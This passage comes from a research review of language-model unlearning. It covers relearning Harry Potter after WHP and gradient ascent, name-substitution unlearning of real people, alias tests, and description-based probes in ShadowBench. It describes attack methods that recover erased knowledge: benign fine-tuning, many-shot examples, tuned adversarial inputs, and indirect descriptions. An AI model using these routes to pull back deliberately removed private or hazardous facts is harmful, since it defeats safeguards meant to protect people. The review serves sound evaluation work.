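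In the printed example, the prompt ends with "his best friends Ron and", and the relearned model completed the sentence exactly as Rowling wrote it. Hermione's name was in the facts used for retraining, so the model only had to recall the words after it. For another prompt, the model produced garbled text about Hedwig, Harry's owl. Training ordinary Llama 2 on the same facts, as a control, did not bring its completions any closer to the novel. The experiment is good evidence that memorized text can be recovered after gradient ascent, but it provides no evidence about unlearning that uses a dictionary to replace names.

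### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works best with text related to the forgotten subject. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three kinds of relearning text: an account of Harry Potter, general material about wizards and magic, and Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin designers use as filler. It first used three methods other than WHP to unlearn Harry Potter from Llama 2. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the new answer.

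| Unlearning method | Before relearning | Harry Potter text | Wizards and magic | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |

The model recovered more from texts closer to the topic, but in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that most of this advantage disappeared when they trained on every text for the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training. In the original comparison, the model went through each of the three texts once, so it trained for more steps on the longer ones. With equal steps, even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other two texts on Harry Potter.

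The BLUR text also contains answers to benchmark questions, a flaw that Hu and colleagues had criticised in earlier work. It gives Harry's birthday and says that Dumbledore left Ron a magical device called the Deluminator, and the benchmark has a question about each. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be new learning from this text.

Yoon and colleagues propose that sentence structure matters more than topic. They measure the similarity of two strings by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, $d_{\text{Lev}}$:

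$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Identical strings score 1. This measures structure only crudely, but two grammar-based measures gave the same ranking in the main experiment, which used TOFU. The model had to forget the full names of some invented authors. One relearning text contained other questions about the same authors and mentioned their names repeatedly. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

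| Relearning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The forgotten names reappeared only with the second text, which did not contain them. TOFU uses fictional authors, so a properly retrained model exists. That model recovered no names from either text.

A further test suggests that this happens because unlearning suppressed the fixed pattern of TOFU's answers, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names. When Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the opening of the answer, it added the correct name about 90% of the time, without any relearning. Training on the same pattern about other people would restore the opening, and the model would then add the name.

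### The Harry Potter version of the syntax experiment

Yoon and colleagues also tried this on Harry Potter, again with gradient ascent instead of WHP's labels. They chose ten questions beginning with "What is", such as "What is Harry Potter's birthday?". The first relearning text was the BLUR account of the main characters, which wholly or partly answers five of the ten questions. The second contained questions and answers about other fictional worlds, including Frodo Baggins's birthday and Sherlock Holmes's address.

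GPT-4o graded the model's answers from 0.1 to 1. Yoon and colleagues plot the scores without giving the numbers, but report that the text about Harry Potter had little effect. The questions about Frodo and Holmes had a strong effect, and sometimes raised the score above its level before unlearning.

That last detail is a reason for caution, because a model can't recover more than it originally learned. Some of the gain must have another source. The base version of Llama 2 has no special training in answering questions, and the second text gave it practice. Training the original model on the same questions would have shown how much this practice helped.

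Structural similarity does not obviously explain the BLUR results either. By the researchers' own measure, the three Harry Potter relearning texts score 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182 for similarity to the forgotten material. These scores fit the finding that all three texts worked about equally well, but they are too close together to test the theory.

A third experiment, in which the model unlearned biochemistry articles, answers part of the objection about practice. A relearning text that imitated the articles' sentences worked much better than one that imitated the test questions. The better text replaced most scientific terms with nonsense but kept "ACE", the name of the enzyme in question, so it still shared some of the topic.

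Hu and colleagues' results suggest that both the form and the topic of a text affect how well it restores unlearned material. In the experiment with names, lists of women's names restored "Anthony Mark" in 20% of cases. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in only 9%, the same as gibberish, although it contained half of the pair. This fits the idea that form matters, since the women's names were also English lists. On hazardous biology, relevant text in German raised accuracy from 24.7% to 43.8%, and the same kind of text in English raised it to 47.8%. German looks quite unlike the English material the model had unlearned, so the shared topic must have helped.

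*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training on related text can strengthen forgotten knowledge even when the text doesn't contain it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning the capital of France also disrupted facts of similar form. Later training that repairs those facts might also restore the capital.

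Topic and sentence structure may not be essential to recovery either. Kodama and colleagues used gradient ascent to erase one logical rule from two-layer networks, then trained the networks only on other rules. The erased rule came back in 46% of runs, even though it shared no variables with the others. In similar tests, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning.

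### An experiment that could decide

The Hermione result can't decide between the two explanations, because the relearning text shared both its topic and its style with the unlearned novels. An experiment would have to vary them separately, starting from the same WHP model:

| | Sentences like those in the novels | A different form |
|---|---|---|
| About Harry Potter, without Hermione | excerpts from the novels | a table of facts in German |
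| About something else | excerpts from another children's fantasy | a table of facts about chemistry |

If training on the other fantasy novel brought back "Hermione Granger" and training on the German table did not, sentence structure would be the main cause. The opposite result would suggest that topic matters more. Every text would need the same number of training steps, with a test after each step, and the questions should have more than one correct answer.

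The experiment would also need a model that had never known the answer. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) is a good example with a simpler kind of model. It gives the unlearned model and a retrained one the same further training, then compares them. Nobody has a Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter, so researchers would have to invent a fictional world and train small models with and without it. They should include that world in pretraining, because facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to erase. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that for two of three unlearning methods, relearning recovered less than 35% of the facts a model had learned in fine-tuning.

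The answer would matter to companies that let customers fine-tune their models. If topic is the main cause, the companies could search customers' training data for the terms in the dictionary. If sentence structure is the main cause, that search would miss a harmless-looking quiz about Frodo Baggins.

Yoon and colleagues suggest rewording the material to be unlearned in many ways before training. On TOFU, this prevented any recovery after 50 steps of unlearning and did less damage to what the model should remember. WHP trains the model on Rowling's own sentences. Adding paraphrases would be a simple change, though nobody seems to have tried it.

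## Replacing the names of real people

Almost every distinctive term in the Harry Potter novels belonged to the unlearn target, so WHP could replace them all. A page about a real person also contains facts about towns, universities and other people, which a model should keep after forgetting the person. Liu and colleagues rebuilt WHP for this case in 2024. Their version replaces only that person's name, so it needs no dictionary of 1,500 terms. They also tested whether nine people stayed forgotten when the questions used an alias.

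### Forgetting a historian but not his birthplace

Liu and colleagues use the example of Wilhelm Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century German historian from Rantzau, in Holstein. After unlearning, the model should not be able to state where he came from or what post he held in Berlin. It should still be able to state that Rantzau is in Holstein, even though his origin and Rantzau's location appear in the same sentence of his Wikipedia page. They call this targeted unlearning.

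Retraining the model without the page would not achieve this, since it might leave knowledge of Wattenbach from other pages and remove some knowledge of Rantzau. Gradient ascent can't separate the two subjects either, because it penalises every token on the page.

If "Paul Marston" replaces "Wilhelm Wattenbach" in "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", the original model has no particular reason to predict Rantzau, Wattenbach's birthplace. Where the page describes Rantzau itself, the town keeps its name, so the model's predictions about it hardly change. A student model trained on these predictions should lose the link between the man and the town but still know where the town is.

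### Knowledge of a person as a confounder

Liu and colleagues used causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations, to work out what quantity the swapped name helps to estimate. A confounder influences two other things and so makes them vary together. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings.

In their account, $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the next word and $E$ is the set of facts about the person. For example, the text "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" continues with "Rantzau". The facts about him determine both the year in the text and the town that follows, so $E$ is a confounder. $X$ and $Y$ also have a direct link, since anyone who reads "in the town of" expects the name of a town. Unlearning should remove the influence of $E$ and keep the direct link.

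To separate them, Liu and colleagues imagine worlds in which Wattenbach led a different life. If $E$ held only his birth year and birthplace, its real value would be (1819, Rantzau), and in another world it might be (1923, New York). A standard result called backdoor adjustment then gives the prediction they want:

$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\, p(E=e)$$

- $p(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the probability of each next word when the real facts of Wattenbach's life have no special influence. The notation $do(X=x)$ means that someone sets the text to $x$ from outside, so its wording is not evidence about him.
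- $p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)$ is the probability of each next word in a world where the facts about him are $e$.
- $p(E=e)$ is the weight given to that world. Liu and colleagues give the life of every real person the same weight.
- The sum runs over all these possible lives.

An ordinary prediction would use $p(E=e \mid X=x)$ in place of $p(E=e)$. The year 1819 in the text would then count as evidence for the real facts, so those facts would receive more of the weight.

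A language model has learned only about the real world, so it cannot directly make predictions for the other worlds. Liu and colleagues get around this by replacing names. To estimate what would follow if Wattenbach had lived Alan Turing's life, they have the model continue the text as if it were about Turing, then change the name back to Wattenbach. In these terms, WHP estimates the sum from a single alternative life.

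The account assumes that facts about everything else, such as the location of Rantzau, are the same in every world, and that the text influences the next word and not the reverse. Liu and colleagues give an example that breaks the second assumption: "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach". The name comes last, so the text before it contains nothing to replace. They suggest rewriting such documents in the style of Wikipedia, where most sentences begin with the person's name.

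This exception matters for unlisted references. A user who describes a historian from Rantzau and asks for his name also goes from the facts to the name, and the method gives the model little training in that direction.

The formula averages over the lives of real people, but the experiments substitute random names from GPT-4, such as Theopompus Philotheou and Amy Blackwood. The model probably has no information about most of these names and generates a life to suit each one. Liu and colleagues chose obscure names because they worked better than well-known ones, which the causal account does not predict. The account still gives a reason to use several names, and *CiPO* (2026) later adapted it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

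### From one substitute name to twenty

The method turns the formula into the following procedure:

1. Replace the person's name on the page with a substitute, such as Paul Marston.
2. Put an instruction in front of the page to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and record the original model's probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Wherever the model gives probability to the name "Paul Marston", move it to "Wilhelm Wattenbach".
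4. Do the same with 19 other names and average the 20 sets of probabilities.
5. Train the student on the original page to match this average at every position.

The last step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. Eldan and Russinovich's implementation of WHP used only the most likely token at each position as the label. The new student learns the whole distribution, so it can also learn how uncertain the teacher is.

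Changing the name back fixes the fault that made WHP's Harry introduce himself as Jon. Liu and colleagues tested what happens without this step, using famous people as substitutes to make the effect easier to see. They replaced the actress Dany Robin with Donald Trump. When asked for Robin's birth name, the student replied that Donald Trump's birth name was Donald John Trump.

The instruction in the second step deals with clues that remain on the page after the name is replaced. Under the name Paul Marston, the page still describes a historian who worked on the *Monumenta Germaniae Historica*, a collection of medieval sources, and then taught at Heidelberg. The original model might recognise Wattenbach from these unlisted references. The instruction is meant to keep it writing about Marston anyway. Without the instruction, the student made up more answers and revealed more of what it was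 meant to forget when attacked.

Averaging the teacher's predictions across several substitute names helps prevent the model from confidently inventing facts. A model that has seen only one substitute may wrongly learn that Wattenbach came from London. The table uses made-up probabilities for the word after "was born in the town of" to show how three substitutes can make the teacher less certain.

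| Next word | Real name | Paul Marston | Wilhelm Falk | Giovanni Carbone | Average of the three substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rantzau | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| London | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Berlin | 10% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 15% |
| Naples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 15% |
| Anything else | 30% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

No town stands out in the average. A phrase like "I don't know" can then become the most likely answer, probably because it suits all the substitutes equally and keeps its share while the specific answers lose theirs. Liu and colleagues varied the number of names, running each setting 30 times, and found that more names led to fewer made-up answers and more consistent results. The student had trained only on Wikipedia pages, but it also learned to say that it didn't know when asked a question.

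However, averaging can't remove a clue that all 20 versions of the page contain, so only the instruction works against such clues. If the *Monumenta* and Heidelberg are enough to identify Wattenbach, the original model may predict "Berlin" as his next post under every name, and the average will still contain it.

Averaging over more substitutes also makes the model less like one that was never trained on the data. Liu and colleagues measured this on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, for which a model retrained without the data exists. They replaced book titles as well as names, turning *Shale Stories* into *Slate Tales*, so that the model could still guess the subject from the title. The student's answers resembled the retrained model's more closely with one substitute than with 20. The retrained model tended to favour some wrong answers strongly, while averaging made the alternatives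 about equally likely. A developer therefore has to choose between a model that says it doesn't know and one that behaves like a retrained model.

### Software that finds every mention

To change a name back, the program has to find every reference to the person on the page. A search for "Wilhelm Wattenbach" would miss references that use only "Wattenbach". Liu and colleagues used coreference resolution software, which groups all the expressions in a document that refer to the same thing.

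This addresses part of the dictionary's problem. A list of terms doesn't show whether "Tom" means Voldemort or someone else, but coreference software processes the whole document and uses the context of each mention. If a page introduces a politician by his full name and later uses his nickname, the software can connect the two without anyone having listed the nickname.

Coreference resolution still makes mistakes, particularly on long texts. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) explains that widely used training collections consist mostly of short and medium-length documents, often under 1,000 tokens, because human annotators find it hard to keep track of references over longer stretches. The Wikipedia pages in Liu and colleagues' experiments are close to that length, averaging 1,110 tokens, while the Harry Potter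 novels have 2.1 million.

Fiction adds further difficulties because characters may change form or know things that others don't, as in a collection of fantasy stories that Novák and colleagues describe. The collection's annotators mark references from the viewpoint of an all-knowing author. Software would need that author's knowledge to connect the schoolboy Tom Riddle with Voldemort before the second Harry Potter novel reveals that they are one person.

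Even perfect software would find only the aliases in the document it was given, so it would miss a nickname that people use elsewhere but that never appears on the Wikipedia page.

### A hundred people whom few readers look up

Liu and colleagues built a test set called WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning) of 100 people whose Wikipedia pages each averaged fewer than 2,000 views a month. They left out celebrities and former US presidents because facts about them occur in so many documents and involve so many other subjects that removing them without damaging the model would be impractical. Leaving them out makes the task easier, since a famous person usually has more nicknames and many more associated words. *Who's Harry Potter?* attempted a harder, famous target, as does *ShadowBench* (2026), which tests unlearning on Elon Musk.

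GPT-4 wrote up to 20 questions from each page. The chat version of Llama 2 7B then answered them without seeing the page. Liu and colleagues kept only the questions it got right and required at least four per person. This left 476 questions that the model could answer correctly before unlearning. Another 1,826 questions cover subjects linked from the pages, such as Rantzau, and 493 cover popular people whom unlearning should not affect.

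The instructions to GPT-4 required the target's full name in every question. The main results therefore show only how the model responds to the name it trained on, not to nicknames or descriptions.

The main measure, which Liu and colleagues call unlearning efficacy, combines two scores. One is based on ROUGE, the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order. The other is GPT-4's rating of how well the answer protects the facts. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the forgetting score is their harmonic mean, multiplied by 100:

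$$\text{Forgetting score} = 100 \times \frac{2(1-R)P}{(1-R)+P}$$

$R$ is the ROUGE score and $P$ is the privacy rating. A model that has unlearned a person should score high, but so will a model that never learned about the person or one that produces gibberish.

### Results against WHP and other methods

Liu and colleagues compared their method with seven alternatives, including their own version of WHP, which omits the reinforced model. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of privacy and answer quality, along with the share of questions to which the model replied that it had no information.

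| Method | Privacy | Quality | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 69% |
| NPO, a gentler form of gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.16 | 32% |
| An instruction to act as if the person were unknown | 0.88 | 0.85 | 88% |
| Training on the answers produced by that instruction | 0.88 | 0.72 | 85% |
| Deliberate imagination, which lowers the logit of each original token | 0.87 | 0.57 | 60% |
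| WHP, name replacement only | 0.75 | 0.67 | 49% |
| New method with one substitute | 0.93 | 0.63 | 82% |
| New method with 20 substitutes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 84% |

The version with one substitute name already protected the facts much better than WHP, so much of the improvement in privacy comes from the instruction and from changing the name back. Using 20 names instead of one mainly improved the quality of the answers.

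In the last column, GPT-4 counted 69% of gradient ascent's replies as saying that the information was unavailable, although the replies were mostly gibberish. GPT-4 had only two categories to choose from, and gibberish doesn't answer a question. Liu and colleagues write that their method responded in this way to more than 90% of questions, but the table gives 84%. The difference may arise because their charts show each score as a share of the best method's score, and 84 is about 95% of the best score, 88.

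The answers about Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet, illustrate these numbers. After unlearning with WHP, the answer described him as a Swiss-Italian mathematician who lived from 1684 to 1743. With the new method, the answer was an apology that no information could be found on a person of that name, which would be much better for a living person than a false biography.

The new method also preserved more unrelated knowledge than an instruction to forget. With that instruction in its prompt, the model refused to discuss Varchi, but it also refused to name the reality show Donald Trump hosted. The student model trained with the new method still named *The Apprentice*, although its training included no pages on people whose information it was meant to retain. Liu and colleagues concede that the student lost some unrelated knowledge.

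They tried two attacks on models that had unlearned two people at a time. The first put up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people before the question about the target. The second added adjustable numerical inputs to the question and tuned them until the model began an agreeable reply. The table gives the forgetting scores, along with results for questions in Spanish and French.

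| Method | English | Spanish | French | Many examples | Tuned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 82.94 | 90.11 | 84.93 | 5.00 | 29.65 |
| WHP | 75.89 | 76.37 | 70.36 | 71.24 | 74.78 |
| New method with one substitute | 87.07 | 83.71 | 88.06 | 90.46 | 73.04 |
| New method with 20 substitutes | 86.42 | 83.91 | 87.01 | 86.72 | 75.80 |

The examples almost completely defeated the instruction, which suggests that the instruction had only hidden the knowledge. The new method resisted the examples well, but the tuned inputs reduced its score to about the level of WHP. The Spanish and French results provide little evidence about aliases, because names normally stay the same in those languages.

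In another variant, the student trained on false biographies that GPT-4 wrote, and it forgot the real people almost as well. This could help with the difficulty Shostack raised about private individuals, since a developer could do the unlearning without first collecting the facts to be forgotten. Testing the result would still require some of those facts.

### A second team's multiple-choice test

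An independent test on ten of the same people had much less favourable results. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that name replacement adds false connections to a model without removing the true ones. They call this obfuscation. If they are right, the model should still find the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 74.3% of five-option questions about the targets correctly before unlearning and 36.7% afterwards, compared with 20% for guessing. They applied unlearning to two people at a time, and the results varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing for two of the five pairs, but rose from 49% to 72% for another.

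On yes/no questions, the unlearned model answered "Yes" whenever the target's name appeared, whether the statement about the person was true or false. These answers are no evidence that the model retained facts about the person, but this strange side effect would reveal to a user that something had been done to the name.

Only 9% of the model's answers to open questions were that it had no information. The model described Wattenbach as Chancellor of Germany and placed Rantzau in the state of New York. The second error is the kind that targeted unlearning should prevent, and Sun and colleagues trace it to a training passage in which the United States had replaced Germany.

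These results don't necessarily apply to Liu and colleagues' method. Sun and colleagues had the original model write passages about other people, then inserted the target's name, so their student trained on invented careers. Liu and colleagues' standard version trains on the person's real page with averaged predictions. This difference may be why Sun and colleagues' student made up answers while Liu and colleagues' model declined most questions. But Liu and colleagues did not test with multiple-choice questions, which might show that their method also leaves some knowledge in the model.

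Sun and colleagues propose training the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. This reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 18.9%, and the model declined to answer 93% of the open-ended questions. The accuracy is low partly because the training used the same type of question as the test. The open-ended questions are a better test of unlearning, but a model can decline to answer and still have the knowledge.

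### Nine people under another name

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for aliases of the people in their test set and checked the suggestions by hand. Only nine people had a confirmed alias. One was José Batlle y Ordóñez, a former president of Uruguay also known as Pepe Batlle. They then put the questions about these nine to the unlearned models twice, first with the usual name and then with the alias. These are the forgetting scores:

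| Method | Usual name | Alias | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 90.13 | 89.72 | −0.41 |
| NPO | 77.29 | 77.63 | +0.34 |
| Training on the answers to an instruction | 85.63 | 82.83 | −2.80 |
| Deliberate imagination | 85.67 | 85.28 | −0.39 |
| WHP | 72.16 | 86.19 | +14.03 |
| New method with one substitute | 85.95 | 89.06 | +3.11 |
| New method with 20 substitutes | 84.13 | 88.90 | +4.77 |

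With aliases, the scores rose for WHP and both versions of the new method. If the unlearning had worked only for the usual name, the aliases should have brought the facts back and lowered the scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that most methods are robust to a change of name. This is the best evidence so far that unlearning done under one name can also work for another, and it suggests that developers don't need to list every alias.

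But nine people is a small sample. The full set has just under five questions per person, so the nine probably account for about 43 questions. If each answer were either right or wrong, a score near 80 based on 43 answers would have a standard error of about six points. Chance could easily produce the new method's gain of 4.77. WHP's gain of 14 is harder to attribute to chance, though it may come from only a few of the nine.

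Liu and colleagues also note that a few of the aliases appear in the training documents, though not often, so these were not new to the unlearned models. "Pepe Batlle" also contains the surname from the full name, so the model may have reacted to "Batlle" alone. "Don Pepe", another of his nicknames, would have been a harder test.

The most serious weakness is that the table has no scores from before unlearning. Liu and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 2 answered correctly under the usual name, but they don't report asking it the same questions with the aliases. If Llama 2 had never learned who Pepe Batlle was, it would score high with that name whether or not unlearning had any effect.

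WHP's results make this more plausible. If forgetting spreads from a name to an alias, it should be no stronger for the alias than for the name, yet WHP scored 14 points higher with the aliases. Something else must have made those questions harder for the model, and the obvious explanation is that it didn't know the aliases. The scoring may have added to the effect. Sun and colleagues point out that a made-up answer often shares more words with the correct answer than a refusal does. If unfamiliar names led WHP to refuse more often, its score would rise.

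Later work confirms that models often fail to connect a fact with a second name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same facts under different names, taken from Wikipedia's redirects. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly called David Guetta a DJ but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. Small changes in spelling made little difference, but alternative names and abbreviations changed the result much more often. The models did not include Llama 2 but did include its successor, Llama 3.1.

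The same experiments also give some reason to expect forgetting to spread from one of a person's names to another. For the models with known training data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often that data mentioned each person under any name, and how often under the particular name in the question. Both counts helped to predict whether the model would answer correctly. For alternative names in Pythia-12B, the correlation between correct answers and total mentions was 0.146 after accounting for mentions of the particular name. The correlations are weak, but they suggest that a model can use some of what it learned under one name to answer questions that use another.

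Llama 2's ignorance of the aliases may not explain the whole result. If the model had not known them, the scores should have risen for every method, but four of the seven barely moved or fell. Gradient ascent had little room to improve, since it produced gibberish in either case. NPO had more room, but its score rose by only 0.34. Its answers were also often poor, so it is hard to tell what its score measures.

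Aliases that a model knows well are most likely to bring knowledge back. Russian questions with "Harry Potter" in Cyrillic brought knowledge back for WHP, and Llama 2 probably knew few of the nine aliases as well as that spelling.

Asking the original Llama 2 the same 43 or so questions would largely settle whether forgetting had spread to the aliases. If the original scored 50 with the aliases, WHP's 86.19 would be a large increase and good evidence that forgetting had spread. If it already scored 85, WHP had almost nothing left to remove. A larger test could keep only the alias questions that the model answers correctly before unlearning, as Liu and colleagues did for the usual names.

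## Questions and pictures that identify a target without a name

The test on nine people swapped one name for another. Several studies from 2026 refer to the target by a description, a placeholder or a photograph rather than a name. None tests WHP. Most test gradient ascent and related methods, which train a model against the correct answers instead of towards generic ones, so their percentages can't show how much a WHP model would leak.

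They do relate to a weakness of the real-person version of WHP, which gives the model little training in going from the facts to a name. The Harry Potter version probably has less of this weakness, because names occur throughout a novel, often after a description, and WHP trains the model on a generic label where a listed name first appears in each block.

### A second fact about an unnamed person

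In *ShadowBench*, a benchmark from November 2026, Sujan Maharjan and Lu Liu give a model one fact about an unnamed person and ask it to pick a second fact about the same person from four options, so guessing would score 25%. In one question, "the subject" founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the correct option describes the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The model is supposed to recognise Jeff Bezos in both.

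The facts come from Wikipedia as of 1 January 2023 and cover 481 people in technology, tennis and acting. Half of the questions are about people in the most popular tenth of their field, judged by page views, references and article length, and half are about people in the least popular tenth. Maharjan and Liu replaced names and pronouns with "the subject" and checked by hand that each fact identified only one person. In a sample of ten people, 2.1% of the Wikipedia sentences remained after this process. Each fact is used as a clue to every other fact about the same person, so ten facts about one person yield 90 questions. The whole test has 7,074 questions.

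In early versions that removed only the names, models could answer by matching a "she" in the question to the only woman among the options. Even without pronouns, a mention of the women's tennis tour or a Best Actress award revealed the person's gender. Dates also revealed answers, since a pioneer of the 1950s is easy to tell from a chief executive of the 2020s. In the final version, the wrong options describe people of the same gender and popularity group as the target, with careers within 25 years of the target's.

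The main control repeats each question with the name put back, which shows how much the score drops without it. But there is no control for topic. A model with no knowledge of Bezos might still connect a space company with another technology business, so it could score somewhat above 25%.

### Elon Musk after unlearning

For their main unlearning test, Maharjan and Liu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 300 questions and answers about Elon Musk, all naming him. They used these to train two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. The last two methods included a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. They kept versions that no longer produced Musk's name when asked about him directly but could still write coherently.

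They then tested these models on questions that the originals had answered correctly after working out that the subject was Musk, so the originals score 100% by construction. The last column gives perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so it rises as a model gets worse at predicting language.

| Model and method | Correct, Musk | Named Musk in its reasoning | Correct, other people | Perplexity |
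|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 13.1 |
| Gradient difference | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| NPO | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% | 57.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
| NPO | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

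Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it named Musk in that reasoning in about 90% of cases. For example, when given a clue about a tunnelling company, it wrote that Musk had started the Boring Company and chose the option about SolarCity, which he had helped to finance.

Its accuracy on Musk fell to between 58% and 69%, but its accuracy on people it was supposed to remember also fell, to between 74% and 77%, so much of the loss was general damage. The choice of questions exaggerates both falls because it starts the model at 100%. Any change to the weights will turn some lucky answers into mistakes, and there are no wrong answers to turn into right ones. The percentages for Qwen3 are consistent with a set of 77 questions, which is too few to rank the three methods.

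Llama 3 lost the link to Musk only as its general ability collapsed. With NPO, it did almost as badly on other people as on him. Damage alone can't explain the loss, though, because Qwen3 reached a higher perplexity with NPO than Llama 3 did with gradient difference, yet still named Musk 92% of the time.

Maharjan and Liu call their result an "illusion of forgetting", meaning that the models appear to have forgotten Musk when a question names him. Their scores show this less clearly for Qwen3. The word overlap between its answers to direct questions and the correct answers was 0.311 before unlearning and still 0.272 after gradient ascent. NPO lowered the overlap to 0.112, but it lowered the score for people the model should remember about as much, from 0.272 to 0.102. The perplexity of the correct answers about Musk is better evidence of forgetting. It rose from 2.5 to at least 70 with every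 method, and rose much less for other people. The finding that a description still leads Qwen3 to Musk doesn't depend on how well the model forgot him when named.

### From the name to the fact and back

The table also shows that, after gradient ascent, Qwen3 named Musk in 93.5% of cases but answered only 58.4% correctly, so in at least 35% it identified him and still chose the wrong option. This suggests that its ability to get from a fact to Musk survived unlearning, even where it failed to finish the task.

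The training data may explain this. All 300 questions went from Musk's name to a fact about him. The test can be solved entirely from facts to names, because the prompt tells the model to work out whom the clue describes, then whom each option describes, and look for a match. The unlearning training did not target those steps.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tested the two directions separately. They trained several vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on about 60 invented people, then applied unlearning to five of them. One method changed only the weights most involved in processing language. Afterwards, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL could supply the fact for a given person in 4% of cases, but it could name the person for a given fact in 60%. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 40% and 100%.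 The test covered only facts that the models could supply in both directions before unlearning. The researchers note that the difference can be reversed in other models, so a developer has to test both directions.

### Forbidding the name

Maharjan and Liu tested whether Qwen3 was using the subject's name in its reasoning or only mentioning it. They repeated 50 questions that it had answered correctly, adding the instruction "Do not mention the subject's name in your thought process." Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. They conclude that the model needs the name to connect the two facts.

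The fall suggests that writing the name helps, but 63% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so writing it isn't always necessary. The instruction may also have disrupted the reasoning in other ways. Forbidding an unrelated word would have shown how much of the fall came from following any such rule.

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge included sensitive information in its reasoning for 19.7% of test questions. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) warns that changing how a model reasons can distort such measurements. In one of its runs, suppressing the reasoning raised accuracy to the maximum, the opposite of what happened when Qwen3 had to avoid the name.

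Llama 2 doesn't write out its reasoning in this way by default, and the WHP tests mostly examined its final answers. A developer who applied WHP to a reasoning model could remove the name from every answer and still find it in the reasoning steps, so tests of name replacement need to check those steps too.

### People the model never named

Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO experiment on Qwen3 with popular and lesser-known targets from all three fields. The popular technology target is Musk.

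| Field | Popular: correct | Popular: named | Lesser-known: correct | Lesser-known: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate for popular targets as "over 74%", the lowest of the three rates in the table, so it does not conflict with the figure of about 90% for Musk. "At least 74%" would have been exact. Accuracy in the popular acting result was only about 12 percentage points above guessing, which shows that naming someone does not always lead to the right answer.

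With lesser-known targets, the model never wrote the name but chose the correct fact in 60% to 90% of cases. Maharjan and Liu think it had learned direct links between facts about the same person and could use them without identifying the person. If so, a filter that searches the model's output for names would find nothing. Changing what the model predicts after a name might not weaken these links, because they don't involve the name.

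The evidence for this is weak. The benchmark has only about 8 to 11 questions per lesser-known person on average, so if each result concerns one person, one answer could change it by 10 points or more. The table also doesn't show how often the original model named these people. If it never did, the 0% isn't an effect of unlearning. A model could also have matched some of the facts by topic, and ruling that out would require a comparison with a model that had never learned about the targets.

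### A description is usually a weaker route than a name

The same benchmark also contains a more reassuring result for anyone who relies on a list of names. Models that have not unlearned anything do worse when the name is missing. Maharjan and Liu tested five in the spring of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the percentages of correct answers with the name in the question and without it:

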